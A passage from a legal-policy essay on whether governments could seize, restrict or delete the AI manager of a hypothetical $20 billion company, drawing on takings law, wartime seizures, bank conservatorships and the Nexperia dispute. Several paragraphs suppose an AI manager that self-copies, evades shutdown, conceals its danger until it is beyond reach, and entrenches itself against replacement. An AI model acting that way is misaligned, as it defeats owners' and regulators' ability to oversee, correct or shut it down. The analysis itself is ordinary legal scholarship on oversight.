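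Few courts have applied this to AI. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that makes developers publish general information about their training data, arguing that the law took trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret, and xAI appealed. A law that required companies to publish their weights would be much easier to challenge. In the tobacco case, one judge thought that forced publication of a secret formula was a total loss of property and therefore automatically a taking. Another would have applied that rule only to land, but still found a taking under the *Penn Central* factors.

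The example company could make such a claim only if it owned the weights. Many companies rent their AI from a developer, who would then own the secret and any right to compensation for it. The company might still have its own secrets, such as the records and instructions it used to adapt the model to its business.

If it does own the weights, its claim would depend on what the government did with them:

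- **Inspection.** A safety agency that examined the weights and kept them secret would probably owe nothing, since the company could go on using them exactly as before.
- **Use.** An agency that copied the weights to run a competing state business would be doing something close to what Monsanto complained about. The company could claim the value it lost to the new competitor.
- **Publication.** If every rival could run the same AI manager, the company would lose its advantage and perhaps most of the $14 billion. This is the company's strongest claim.
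- **Deletion.** A law that required the company to destroy the weights because they were dangerous would resemble a ban on heroin. The owners' loss could be as large as from publication, but their claim would be much weaker, because the government would have acquired nothing and courts expect owners of personal property to accept that new rules may make it worthless.

Musser advises regulators who need secret information not to promise to keep it confidential, because such a promise gave Monsanto its claim. He also suggests letting an arbitrator set any compensation. A government that followed this advice could require owners to deposit a copy of the weights with a regulator as a condition of running an AI-managed company. Some scholars would object that the state cannot make companies give up a constitutional right in exchange for a licence. The raisin decision supports them, because the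 Court held that selling an ordinary product is not a favour from the government. But Roberts treated a permit to sell hazardous chemicals differently, and a regulator would say that an AI manager controlling $20 billion is more like a hazardous chemical than an ordinary product.

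## Emergency powers: how far the protections yield to danger

The US government has several times taken over a running company within hours, without first holding a hearing or agreeing on a price. Whether it could keep the company usually depended more on whether Congress had passed a law allowing the takeover than on the size of the danger.

### The steel mills

In 1952, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers called a national strike for April 9. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger soldiers at the front. On April 8, a few hours before the strike was due to start, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay in their jobs and run the mills for the United States.

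The companies sued. One judge refused to halt the seizure on April 9. Another issued an injunction against it on April 30, but an appeals court suspended the injunction the same day. The Supreme Court agreed on May 3 to hear the case and ruled against Truman on June 2, after the government had held the mills for 55 days.

Writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Black held that a president can seize private property only with power from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had it from neither. In 1947 Congress had voted against letting presidents seize plants during labour disputes. Two other statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and complained that one statute was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

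Black wrote that Congress could authorise the government to seize an industry. Justice Douglas, who agreed with him, thought Congress could take over a whole industry to keep the peace between owners and workers, as long as it paid. *Pewee Coal* had confirmed a year earlier that the government must pay even for temporary control. Douglas reasoned that because only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can approve the seizure, either in advance or afterwards.

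The government argued that the companies should let the seizure go ahead and sue for compensation later. Black saw no reason to wait. He replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for a seizure that no law authorised, and that the damage from government management would be hard to measure.

The example company's owners could use that argument to get their company back quickly, but it might not come back intact. If a president seized it without authority and officials deleted the AI manager in the first week, a court might return the company 55 days later worth only $6 billion. The owners would have no clear way to claim the $14 billion it had lost, because no law had authorised the seizure. Since even an illegal seizure could do lasting damage, the owners' lawyers would need an order against deletion in the first few days. They might get one even from a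 judge who let the seizure continue, because keeping a copy of the software would be little burden on the government.

### Seizures during the Second World War

Truman's lawyers pointed to what earlier presidents had done. During the Second World War the government seized companies in labour disputes "more than four dozen times", according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* describes such takeovers as broadly tolerated in wartime.

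Most of President Roosevelt's seizures had better legal support than Truman's seizure of the steel mills. From June 1943 the Smith-Connally Act let the president take over any plant, mine or facility equipped to produce materials useful for the war. Justice Frankfurter examined 12 seizures Roosevelt ordered before the act. Three rested on existing statutes and six came after Congress had declared war, which left three from 1941 that resembled Truman's. The wartime seizures were also temporary. When Roosevelt (1944) seized factories in Toledo, Ohio, he required the War Department to give them up within 60 days after production recovered.

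Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company, is the wartime case most like the example company, because it mainly sold everyday goods to the public. It had 78,000 employees and 30 million customers. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract or obey the federal labour board. Roosevelt ordered the seizure of its Chicago properties on April 25, 1944, and two days later soldiers carried Avery out of his office.

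The government gave the company back in less than two weeks. About 60% of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. The seizure had achieved little, because Avery could still run most of the business by telephone. An AI manager would be even harder to remove by occupying a building. Officials would need the passwords and the cooperation of whoever hosts the software.

In December 1944, after another strike, the government seized Montgomery Ward's operations in nine cities and asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois to confirm that this was legal. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the company argued that no act of Congress authorized the seizure, and the judge ruled for the company. A divided appeals court reversed, reading "production" in the Smith-Connally Act to include handling and transporting goods. The government kept the properties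 until October 18, 1945, after the war had ended, and the Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed as moot.

Montgomery Ward had a reasonable argument that a shop is not a factory, and it won in the first court to consider the question, but it still lost control of its business for almost ten months. A company that relies on the wording of an emergency statute risks having judges interpret it broadly during a war.

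### The powers available now

A president today has less power to seize a factory than Truman had. The seizure provisions that Truman found too slow were in the Defense Production Act of 1950, and Congress let them expire in 1953. A Lawfare article on government shareholdings calls the act the main peacetime tool for shaping industry but notes that much of it has lapsed. Lawfare also examined the act when the Pentagon was threatening to use it against Anthropic. One remaining power lets the president require a company to fill defence orders before anyone else's. Officials could use it to put their orders ahead of those from the example company's 50,000 customers, but not to take the company or dismiss its AI manager.

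The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a more serious threat. Once a president has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad, the act lets the government freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury used the act to freeze KindHearts' assets. The example company's domestic customers and American pension funds would give officials little basis for a freeze, but if its AI manager moved money through a foreign affiliate, that would create the foreign interest the act requires.

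Congress can also pass a new law. jhallard (2026), in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, assumes that a government will rewrite the rules if the stakes are high enough, so the current text of the Defense Production Act matters little. The 2008 financial crisis supports this assumption. President Bush signed a law on July 30 that let a new agency take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the agency did so 38 days later. A new statute would provide the congressional authorization that Truman's seizure of the steel mills lacked. The owners would still have a right to compensation, unless the government could show that the property was dangerous.

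European governments may already have the legal power to take control of an AI-run company. The Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. The European Convention on Human Rights also lets a state suspend the right to property in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", though only as far as the situation strictly requires.

### Why regulators can take a bank first

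Bank regulators can take control of an institution even in peacetime. In May 1946 John Fahey, the federal official in charge of savings associations, put a conservator in control of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California. He alleged that its managers were running it unlawfully and unsafely. The managers had no warning, and the rules gave them a hearing only after they had lost control.

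The Supreme Court upheld the takeover in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). Justice Jackson called the procedure drastic but thought banking required it. Depositors who learn that a regulator is investigating their bank will withdraw their money, so a prior hearing could ruin the bank before anyone decided whether it was sound. He added that the association, having accepted a federal charter, could not enjoy its benefits while attacking its conditions.

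*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) concerned James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank. A grand jury had indicted him for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The FDIC suspended him without a hearing, and the statute allowed up to 90 days for a hearing and a decision. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted this because the public needs to trust its banks and because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause. The timetable would suit a regulator who wanted to suspend an AI manager, but no grand jury can indict software, so the regulator would need some other independent finding.

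Jackson's reasoning about withdrawals does not fit the example company. It might lose some contracts if news of a hearing spread, but its customers buy services and have no deposits to withdraw. His reasoning would apply if the AI manager began holding customers' savings. Officials could argue instead that a hearing would warn the AI manager, but under *Hesai* they would need specific reasons to expect evasion.

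Regulators still act this quickly. They closed Signature Bank in New York on a Sunday in March 2023. In August 2026, an appeals court revived a lawsuit by the bank's investors over the collapse, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Revives Signature Bank Collapse Lawsuit Despite FDIC Objection* (2026).

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In September 2008, the new Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took control, as conservator, of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies with private shareholders that buy and guarantee home loans. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion in return for shares with a 10% dividend.

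On August 17, 2012, as the companies were recovering, the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with one equal to all of the companies' net worth above a reserve. The private shareholders kept their shares but could no longer expect a dividend. In 2013 the companies paid the Treasury $130 billion instead of the $19 billion the old terms would have required.

In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FHFA had acted within its powers. The 2008 law let the agency put the public's interest ahead of the companies' and barred courts from interfering with its work as conservator. The Court agreed with the shareholders that the president must be free to dismiss the agency's director, but would not cancel the new dividend for that reason. Takings Clause claims also failed. Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025) reports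 that the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of one in August 2025.

The shareholders eventually won a contract claim that the FHFA had broken an implied promise of fair dealing in their shares. The first jury could not agree, but in 2023 a second jury awarded $612.4 million, which interest raised to $812 million. The D.C. Circuit upheld the award in July 2026 in *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2026). The judges also refused one group of investors' request for $48 billion. According to KTMC (2026), a law firm that represented the shareholders, no other claim against the new dividend succeeded. By the end of 2022 the companies had paid the Treasury $151.2 billion more than the old terms required, so the award comes to about half a cent for each extra dollar.

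The example company's owners could expect a larger award on the same theory, if they could bring the claim at all. The Fannie and Freddie plaintiffs based their damages on the $1.6 billion that their already cheap shares lost on the day of the announcement. The example company is healthy, so its shares could lose more, as much as $14 billion if investors expected a conservator to remove the AI manager.

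But the D.C. Circuit allowed damages partly because they would not stop the FHFA from doing it again. It also reasoned that the shareholders could not have expected such a dividend, because nobody had imposed one before, but that people who later bought newly issued shares could have. If a conservator diverted the profits of one AI-run company, investors in the next might have a weaker claim.

### Destroying property that is dangerous

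Officials who think an AI manager is dangerous may want to delete the software rather than seize the company. An old line of cases lets governments destroy dangerous property without first holding a hearing, and sometimes without paying the owner.

In October 1906 Chicago health inspectors told the North American Cold Storage Company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone bad. The company refused, and the city blocked its other business to force it to comply. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city could destroy rotten food at once, even though the company wanted a hearing and could have kept the barrels in storage until then. The owner could sue the inspectors afterwards, and they would have to prove to a jury that the poultry was unfit to eat.

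In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for oil terminals the Army had destroyed in wartime. On December 31, 1941, with Japanese troops approaching Manila, US Army engineers blew up the oil companies' storage terminals to keep the enemy from using them. The government later paid for the oil and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The Court compared the Army to officials who pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Justices Black and Douglas dissented because they thought the public should bear a loss that benefited everyone.

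The government can act against an owner who has done nothing wrong. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made landowners cut down healthy cedar trees because the trees carried a disease that killed nearby apple trees. The owners received nothing for the trees. Growing cedars had been legal, but the state legislature decided that the apple orchards mattered more.

The government must show that the danger was real. In 2008 the US Forest Service lit fires on private timberland in California to stop a larger wildfire. The landowner, TrinCo, sued for compensation, claiming a taking. A trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that firefighters had acted out of necessity. The Federal Circuit revived it in *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), ruling that the government must prove that there was an actual emergency, that the danger was imminent, and that burning this land was necessary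 to meet it.

### Whether deleting an AI manager would qualify

The example company's lawyers would first dispute that deleting the AI manager was "necessary". Officials can switch it off, store an encrypted copy on a machine with no network connection, and hold a hearing the following month. They need to delete it only if the stored copy is itself a danger. The nearest equivalent to the Manila terminals would be an attack in which a hostile state's hackers were copying the weights and nobody could shut them out. Deletion would then protect people only if it happened before the hackers finished copying.

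Deletion also has to reduce the danger. If a developer rents the same AI to a thousand companies, deleting the example company's copies leaves all the others running. A judge might then suspect that officials objected to the company's wealth rather than its software. If officials deleted every copy, they could face a thousand claims for compensation.

A court would probably not accept the AI manager's control of $20 billion as evidence of danger, since human executives control far more. It also wouldn't be enough that the AI manager hires lobbyists or that its directors can't follow its reasoning. Evidence of specific conduct would be much stronger, such as server records showing that the AI manager had copied itself to machines the directors didn't know about, or repeated tests showing it evading an order to shut down. A finding by an independent testing body would help most, because it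 could play the same role as the grand jury in *Mallen*.

How closely a judge examined this evidence would depend on the law that officials used. The two Anthropic rulings show the range. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the California judge found no meaningful threat to national security from the company's products. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon had sufficient grounds for seeing a risk that the statute covered, and concluded that it had. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk. If Congress let officials disable any AI system they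 reasonably considered dangerous, a court could uphold a deletion without deciding whether the AI was dangerous.

If the danger was real, the owners would probably lose $14 billion without compensation. If officials had made a mistake, the owners would have a good takings claim, provided a statute had authorised the deletion. The Chicago company could have sued the officials personally, but owners rarely can now, because federal law protects officials from most such lawsuits.

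### How the seizures turned out

The table counts days from the government's action until a court first ruled on its legality.

| Case | Days to first ruling | Did the government's action stand? | What the owners received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | 22 | No; it ended after 55 days | Their mills |
| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | No ruling | The government left within two weeks | Their business |
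| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | About 30 | Yes, after an appeal, until October 1945 | Their business |
| Long Beach Federal, 1946 | Less than 400 | Yes | The association, in 1948 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dividend, 2012 | 774 | Yes | $812 million, upheld after almost 14 years |
| Chicago poultry, 1906 | Less than 800 | Yes | A right to sue if the poultry was sound |
| Manila oil terminals, 1941 | About 3,600 | Yes | Payment for oil and vehicles, nothing for the terminals |

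Of the owners discussed here, only the steel companies got their property back by court order. Public opinion probably helped Montgomery Ward more than the law did.

Judges ruled fastest when the government was still running a business and the owners wanted it back. When the property no longer existed and only money was at stake, the first ruling took about ten years. If officials deleted an AI manager on the first day, they would turn an urgent dispute about control into a slow one about money. Modern courts can still act quickly while something remains to protect. Anthropic received the Pentagon's letters on March 4, 2026, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). By April 8, two courts had ruled, and Metz reports that their rulings went in opposite directions.

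### Whether a profitable company can look like an emergency

Some people already describe AI companies in terms that would justify almost any emergency measure. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and proposes seizing the companies and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". If a court accepted that description, *Caltex* would be a good precedent for paying the owners nothing. The wartime cases also suggest that judges defer more to the government when they share its fear.

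But a company like the example company might never seem dangerous to a judge. It pays its 300 employees, its customers renew their contracts and its accounts balance. Truman lost even though the country was at war and a strike was due to start within hours. An official who could point only to a rising share price would have a much weaker case. Without a new statute, the lack of visible danger is a strong defence.

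A dangerous AI manager could also learn to use this defence. If it wanted lasting power, it would have good reason to obey the law, avoid incidents and keep customers happy until it no longer depended on the company. It would look the same from outside as a harmless one. Emergency powers work well against visible dangers such as a fire or a bank run, but they may come too late against an AI manager that gives no sign of danger until its copies are out of reach.

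A legislature that took this worry seriously would act before an emergency. Bank regulators can intervene over unsafe management before a bank fails, and Congress could give another agency similar power over AI-run companies. The owners would then argue about whether the agency had met the statute's conditions, and *Fahey* suggests they might have to do so after losing control of the company.

The Trump administration needed neither an emergency nor a new statute to negotiate its shareholdings in companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the federal government now owns shares, and sees these stakes as bids for control rather than rescues.

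## Removing the AI manager while the owners keep their shares

A government doesn't have to own any part of a company to end its AI manager's power. It could order the example company to switch the AI off and hire humans, while the pension funds and the founder kept their shares and went on collecting dividends. Most of the owners' protections apply when the state takes property, so they would be much weaker against this kind of order.

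The reply depends on distinguishing control of a company, the power to decide what it does with its assets, from the company's economic value to its owners. A seizure usually takes both. Officials who fear the AI manager care only about control, which is the only one of the two that the manager has.

### Which claims survive

The AI manager has no claim of its own, because it owns nothing and software can't hold a property interest in a job. Human executives are slightly better placed. In FDIC v. Mallen, the Supreme Court accepted that a bank president had such an interest, so the FDIC owed him a hearing. If the company rents its AI, the developer would lose its fees, but that would be a contract dispute over much smaller sums.

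The owners couldn't use the innocent-owner defence, because it applies to forfeiture and nobody would forfeit anything. They could still seek compensation under the *Penn Central* factors, though they would probably lose if the government had banned AI managers generally. They would have stronger arguments about procedure and authority. The company could demand notice and a chance to reply before having to dismiss its manager. Officials would also need a statute or a court order, since the Supreme Court ruled against Truman when he seized the steel mills without legal authority.

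Shareholders elect the directors, who choose the manager, so owners who keep their votes could bring the AI back. The example company's owners would have a $14 billion incentive to do so. The government would therefore need either a lasting ban on AI managers, like the one in Ohio's bill, or someone else to vote the shares. Taking the votes is more intrusive. In *Doehr* the Supreme Court found a deprivation of property even though the owner still had his house, and an owner who can't vote $8 billion of stock has a similar complaint.

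Officials would also have to make sure that the AI no longer ran the company. If the directors appointed a human chief executive who approved whatever the AI recommended, the AI would still be in charge, much as Sewell Avery went on running Montgomery Ward by telephone. An inspector would have to spend months comparing the AI's recommendations with the executive's decisions.

### Nexperia: the minister's order and the court's measures

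In autumn 2025 the Chinese company Wingtech lost control of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia within days but kept its shares in the company. Nexperia makes simple chips for car parts such as headlights and airbags. It has over 12,500 employees and ships more than 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2026). Wingtech had bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, ran Nexperia as its chief executive.

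On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. He believed that Zhang was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the order let him block or reverse harmful company decisions while regular production continued. The order could last up to a year.

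*Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby) reports that American officials had warned the Dutch that Nexperia would go on a trade blacklist unless its Chinese ownership changed. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), the minister, Karremans, denied acting on any country's instructions. In a second letter, in November, he insisted that the order made the state a supervisor and was not a takeover.

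The day after the order, some of Zhang's fellow directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that can investigate a company's management and impose temporary measures in the meantime. The Dutch lawyer Hennis writes in *Nexperia* (2025) that the chamber granted their request within hours and without hearing Zhang or Wingtech, which it had never done before. It explained afterwards that it had needed to freeze the situation until a full hearing a few days later.

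The chamber gave two main reasons. Zhang had told Nexperia to order €200 million of products it didn't need from a Chinese company in which he had a controlling interest. He had also failed to set up a supervisory board that Nexperia had promised the Dutch state, and had dismissed a fellow director and several managers.

| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who began it | The economic affairs minister | Zhang's fellow directors |
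| Legal basis | Goods Availability Act of 1952 | Ordinary Dutch company law |
| Purpose | To protect Europe's supply of chips | To protect Nexperia |
| Effect on management | The minister could block or reverse decisions | Suspension of Zhang; a temporary director with a casting vote |
| Effect on the shares | None | Transfer of all but one to an administrator |
| Position in November 2026 | On hold since November 19, 2025 | In force, with extra measures |

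The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) denies responsibility for the suspension of Zhang and the transfer of the shares. That is legally correct, but the government's order and the court's measures influenced each other in practice. The state joined the court case to explain its order, and Hennis notes that the chamber cited the order, along with American export restrictions, among the dangers that justified acting without a hearing.

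### The export ban and the carmakers

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom, then ships them to Asia, where workers cut them into chips and package them. About 70% of its shipments used to come from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

On October 4, 2025, the Chinese government began requiring a licence for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and customers soon ran short of chips. Honda cut production at a plant in Canada, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers. DutchNews (2026) reports that some European production lines stopped for several weeks.

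China began allowing chip exports again after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in late October. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it. Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) points out that he did not revoke it, and Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of production resources or knowledge between its sites. Dow Jones reported that the Netherlands had handed control back to Wingtech, then corrected the story because the court's measures remained in force.

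By then Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary had declared itself independent, and the European headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, complaining that the subsidiary hadn't paid, according to Evertiq (2026). Several carmakers reportedly got around this by buying wafers from Nexperia in Europe and shipping them to the Chinese unit themselves, as Automotive Logistics' *Dutch Enterprise Chamber orders investigation into Nexperia and Wingtech dispute* describes.

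On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the transfer did not expropriate the shares, which "are and remain the property of Yuching Holding", a Wingtech subsidiary. Yuching had temporarily lost its majority of the votes. The court left it one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and see the information shareholders receive. It added that the minister's order had played no role in the ruling.

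Hennis had argued in October that transferring shares, even in trust, conflicts with the right to property in the European Convention. The court's answer on expropriation doesn't fully settle that objection, because the Convention also covers state control over how people use their property. But a state has more freedom when it only controls the use of property than when it takes it, and it doesn't always have to compensate the owners.

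### Lawsuits in two countries

Wingtech did not accept that it had kept anything of value. It appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and in January 2026 it sought international arbitration and damages of up to $8 billion, according to The Standard's *Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan damages in new suit against Nexperia*. That is more than Wingtech paid for Nexperia. Techzine reports that legal experts consider full compensation unlikely.

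In May, Wingtech also sued Nexperia and three individuals in Dongguan under a Chinese law against foreign sanctions. It asked for 8 billion yuan and to regain control of Nexperia. On September 1, it disclosed that the Dongguan court had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026).

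In November, a court in The Hague barred Nexperia's Chinese unit from using a Chinese judgment inside the European Union to limit Nexperia's intellectual property rights. The same month, Nexperia sued its parent for $2 billion over damage it says the breakaway Chinese unit has caused, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. In one of them, Wingtech demanded all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch company free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Wingtech could be fined up to €300 million for disobeying, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch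 court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The ruling also confirmed that the court's appointees may look for a long-term solution, and they will now ask investors about buying a majority or a minority stake. Wingtech says the appointees have already proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in everything else, which it calls expropriation. The appointees deny trying to expropriate anyone and say they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake.

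If they did sell one, Wingtech might get a fair price and still lose any chance of running Nexperia again. The example company's owners would have more to fear from such a sale, because an administrator who sold the company after removing the AI manager would get about $6 billion, and the owners' $14 billion loss would become permanent.

### What carries over to an AI manager

Zhang was Nexperia's chief executive and its parent's controlling shareholder, but a court stripped him of control within days. He has not regained it in more than a year, even though his company owns the shares. Germany similarly took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but left Rosneft as their owner. An AI manager should be easier to dismiss than Zhang because it has no shares and no legal standing.

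However, the court removed Zhang, not the Dutch minister, who could only block decisions. The court acted in Nexperia's interest after Zhang's colleagues complained. Any temporary measures the court orders have to serve the company, its business or the investigation. An AI manager that spent company money running copies of itself elsewhere would give a court similar grounds for removal. A court would have much more trouble removing an AI manager that was honest and very profitable, because the judge would have to explain why replacing it was in the company's interest despite a $14 billion loss.

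Fear of an AI manager's influence over the country is a reason for a minister or a legislature to act. Dutch law lets a public prosecutor request an inquiry in the public interest, so the case need not begin with an insider. In the example company it probably couldn't, because directors who approve everything without much scrutiny are unlikely to notice wrongdoing, let alone report it.

Zhang's side also kept part of the business. The Chinese unit found other sources of wafers and built its own software systems after losing access to company accounts in March 2026. The Amsterdam judges could threaten fines but couldn't run a plant in Dongguan. An AI manager wouldn't need a plant to do the same. With a foreign subsidiary, a bank account and some rented servers, a copy of it could keep serving customers after a court at home dismissed it. It would still need humans there to sign documents and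 a government willing to shelter it. Wingtech had the support of China, which had its own dispute with the West over chips. The example company's owners are mostly pension funds, and few countries would start a trade dispute on their behalf.

The dispute harmed customers who had no part in it. Karremans had designed his order so that production and exports could continue, but chip supplies stopped because China retaliated. The example company's customers could be harmed without any retaliation. If the replacement manager set worse prices or answered slowly, 50,000 business customers would be affected within weeks.

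The shortages put pressure on the minister but not on the judges. Karremans suspended his order once chips were moving again, and he told parliament that the court's measures made him more confident in doing so. A government that wants an AI manager's removal to last has good reason to get it from a court, because judges, unlike politicians, mostly don't have to answer angry customers.

### The owners' missing $14 billion

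Much of an AI-run company's value may come from who controls it, so removing the AI manager could hurt the owners even if they keep all their shares. In the example company, public shareholders would lose $8.4 billion and the founder $5.6 billion, which is 70% of what they would lose if the entire company were forfeited.

The owners would prefer nationalisation at full market value, under which they would lose nothing. Removing the AI manager without compensating the owners would move a $14 billion cost from taxpayers to pension funds and a founder. They could be expected to resist, since a lawsuit with a 2% chance of saving the manager would be worth $280 million to them, far more than it would cost to bring.

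Wingtech's experience supports the objection, because its shareholders have lost heavily even though the company still has legal title to Nexperia. Wingtech's share price fell by more than 70% between January and mid-November 2026, and its revenue for the first nine months fell by 93%. Part of the drop in revenue is probably an accounting matter, since a parent that loses control of a subsidiary normally stops counting the subsidiary's sales as its own. The trade dispute also did some of the damage.

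The government can reply that a large loss doesn't create a legal claim, and that the brickmaker in *Hadacheck* lost a bigger share of his property's value than the example company's owners would. This is a good answer in court, but it would make it harder for the government to oppose pausing the order. Judges usually let a taking go ahead because the owner can collect compensation afterwards, and a government that denied owing anything for the $14 billion couldn't tell the judge that money would repair the harm later. The owners would fight about as hard as they would against a forfeiture, but their claims would be weaker. They would still need to show that the order was probably unlawful, and they would have fewer ways to do that without a forfeiture or an outright taking to challenge.

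### Reducing the loss

The government could try to reduce the owners' losses by replacing the AI manager with another AI or by handing control to humans gradually. The table assumes that the company would be worth $16 billion with a substitute AI and $9 billion after a gradual handover, but both figures are guesses. Buying the company would cost the public $14 billion, which is the $20 billion price minus the $6 billion value of the business that the government would then own.

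| What the government does | What the owners have afterwards | Owners' loss | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the company and removes the AI manager | $20 billion in cash | None | $14 billion |
| Removes the AI manager and pays nothing | A $6 billion company | $14 billion | None |
| Requires a substitute AI | A $16 billion company | $4 billion | None |
| Requires a two-year handover to humans | A $9 billion company | $11 billion | None |
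| Removes the AI manager and pays half the loss | A $6 billion company and $7 billion in cash | $7 billion | $7 billion |

Replacing the AI manager with another AI helps only if the government fears this particular one. If tests showed that the current manager evaded shutdown, a model from another developer might do most of the same work without evading shutdown. The replacement would not address the concerns of officials who object to any AI controlling $20 billion.

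The size of the loss also depends on how good the available substitutes are. The gap between $20 billion and $6 billion exists because none of them does the job nearly as well. As rival AI systems catch up, the gap should shrink, and the owners will have less reason to defend their current manager. The AI manager could counteract this by making itself hard to replace, for example by keeping poor records or building processes that only it understands. Owners could get some protection by requiring it to document its work and naming a successor in advance.

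A gradual transfer would give human managers time to learn the business, but it would also leave the AI manager with some of its powers when it had the most reason to entrench itself. Officials could remove the most dangerous powers first. On the first day, they could stop the AI manager from copying itself, moving large sums or hiring lobbyists, and let it keep setting prices and answering customers for two more years.

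Letting an official veto the AI manager's decisions would be close to what Karremans did at Nexperia, where he could block transfers of assets while the factories ran as usual. If a veto removed the danger, the owners might lose only a billion or two, and the government might decide that it didn't need to remove the AI manager. But Karremans was watching for machines, money and patents moving to another company, which is visible. An official who had to spot a harmful decision among thousands of software-generated ones each day would have a harder job, and might end up approving everything, as the directors do.

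Compensating shareholders for part of the loss would mainly reduce opposition. With $8.4 billion, the government could compensate the public shareholders in full, leaving only the founder to fight over the other $5.6 billion. The founder would ask why identical shares deserved different treatment, and the greater popularity of pension funds would not be a good enough reason. Compensating every shareholder for half of their loss would be easier to defend.

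Any payment could also encourage people to build companies around AI managers that the government is likely to remove, in the hope of being paid. The judges in the Northern Rock case accepted a similar worry about banks that expect a rescue. A government could limit the problem by offering payment only to people who invested before it announced the rule.

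## How shareholders, employees and customers could resist

People can obstruct a seizure without a good legal claim. The example company's shareholders can elect a board that will fight, its 300 employees can refuse to work for whoever takes over, and its 50,000 business customers can complain to politicians. Officials may also hold back to avoid hurting these people, even if none of them protests.

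### Shareholders and the board

Shareholders have the most money at stake. They would lose $14 billion if the government removed the AI manager, and all $20 billion if it somehow took the whole business through forfeiture. Their main power is to elect the directors, who decide whether the company fights, settles or gives in.

The founder's 40% is nearly enough to decide any vote. If every shareholder voted, the founder would need the support of only a sixth of the public shares. If a fifth of the public shares weren't voted, the founder would need only one in twelve of the rest. A founder who wants to keep the AI manager can therefore probably keep a board that agrees, unless somebody takes the votes away, as the Dutch court did at Nexperia.

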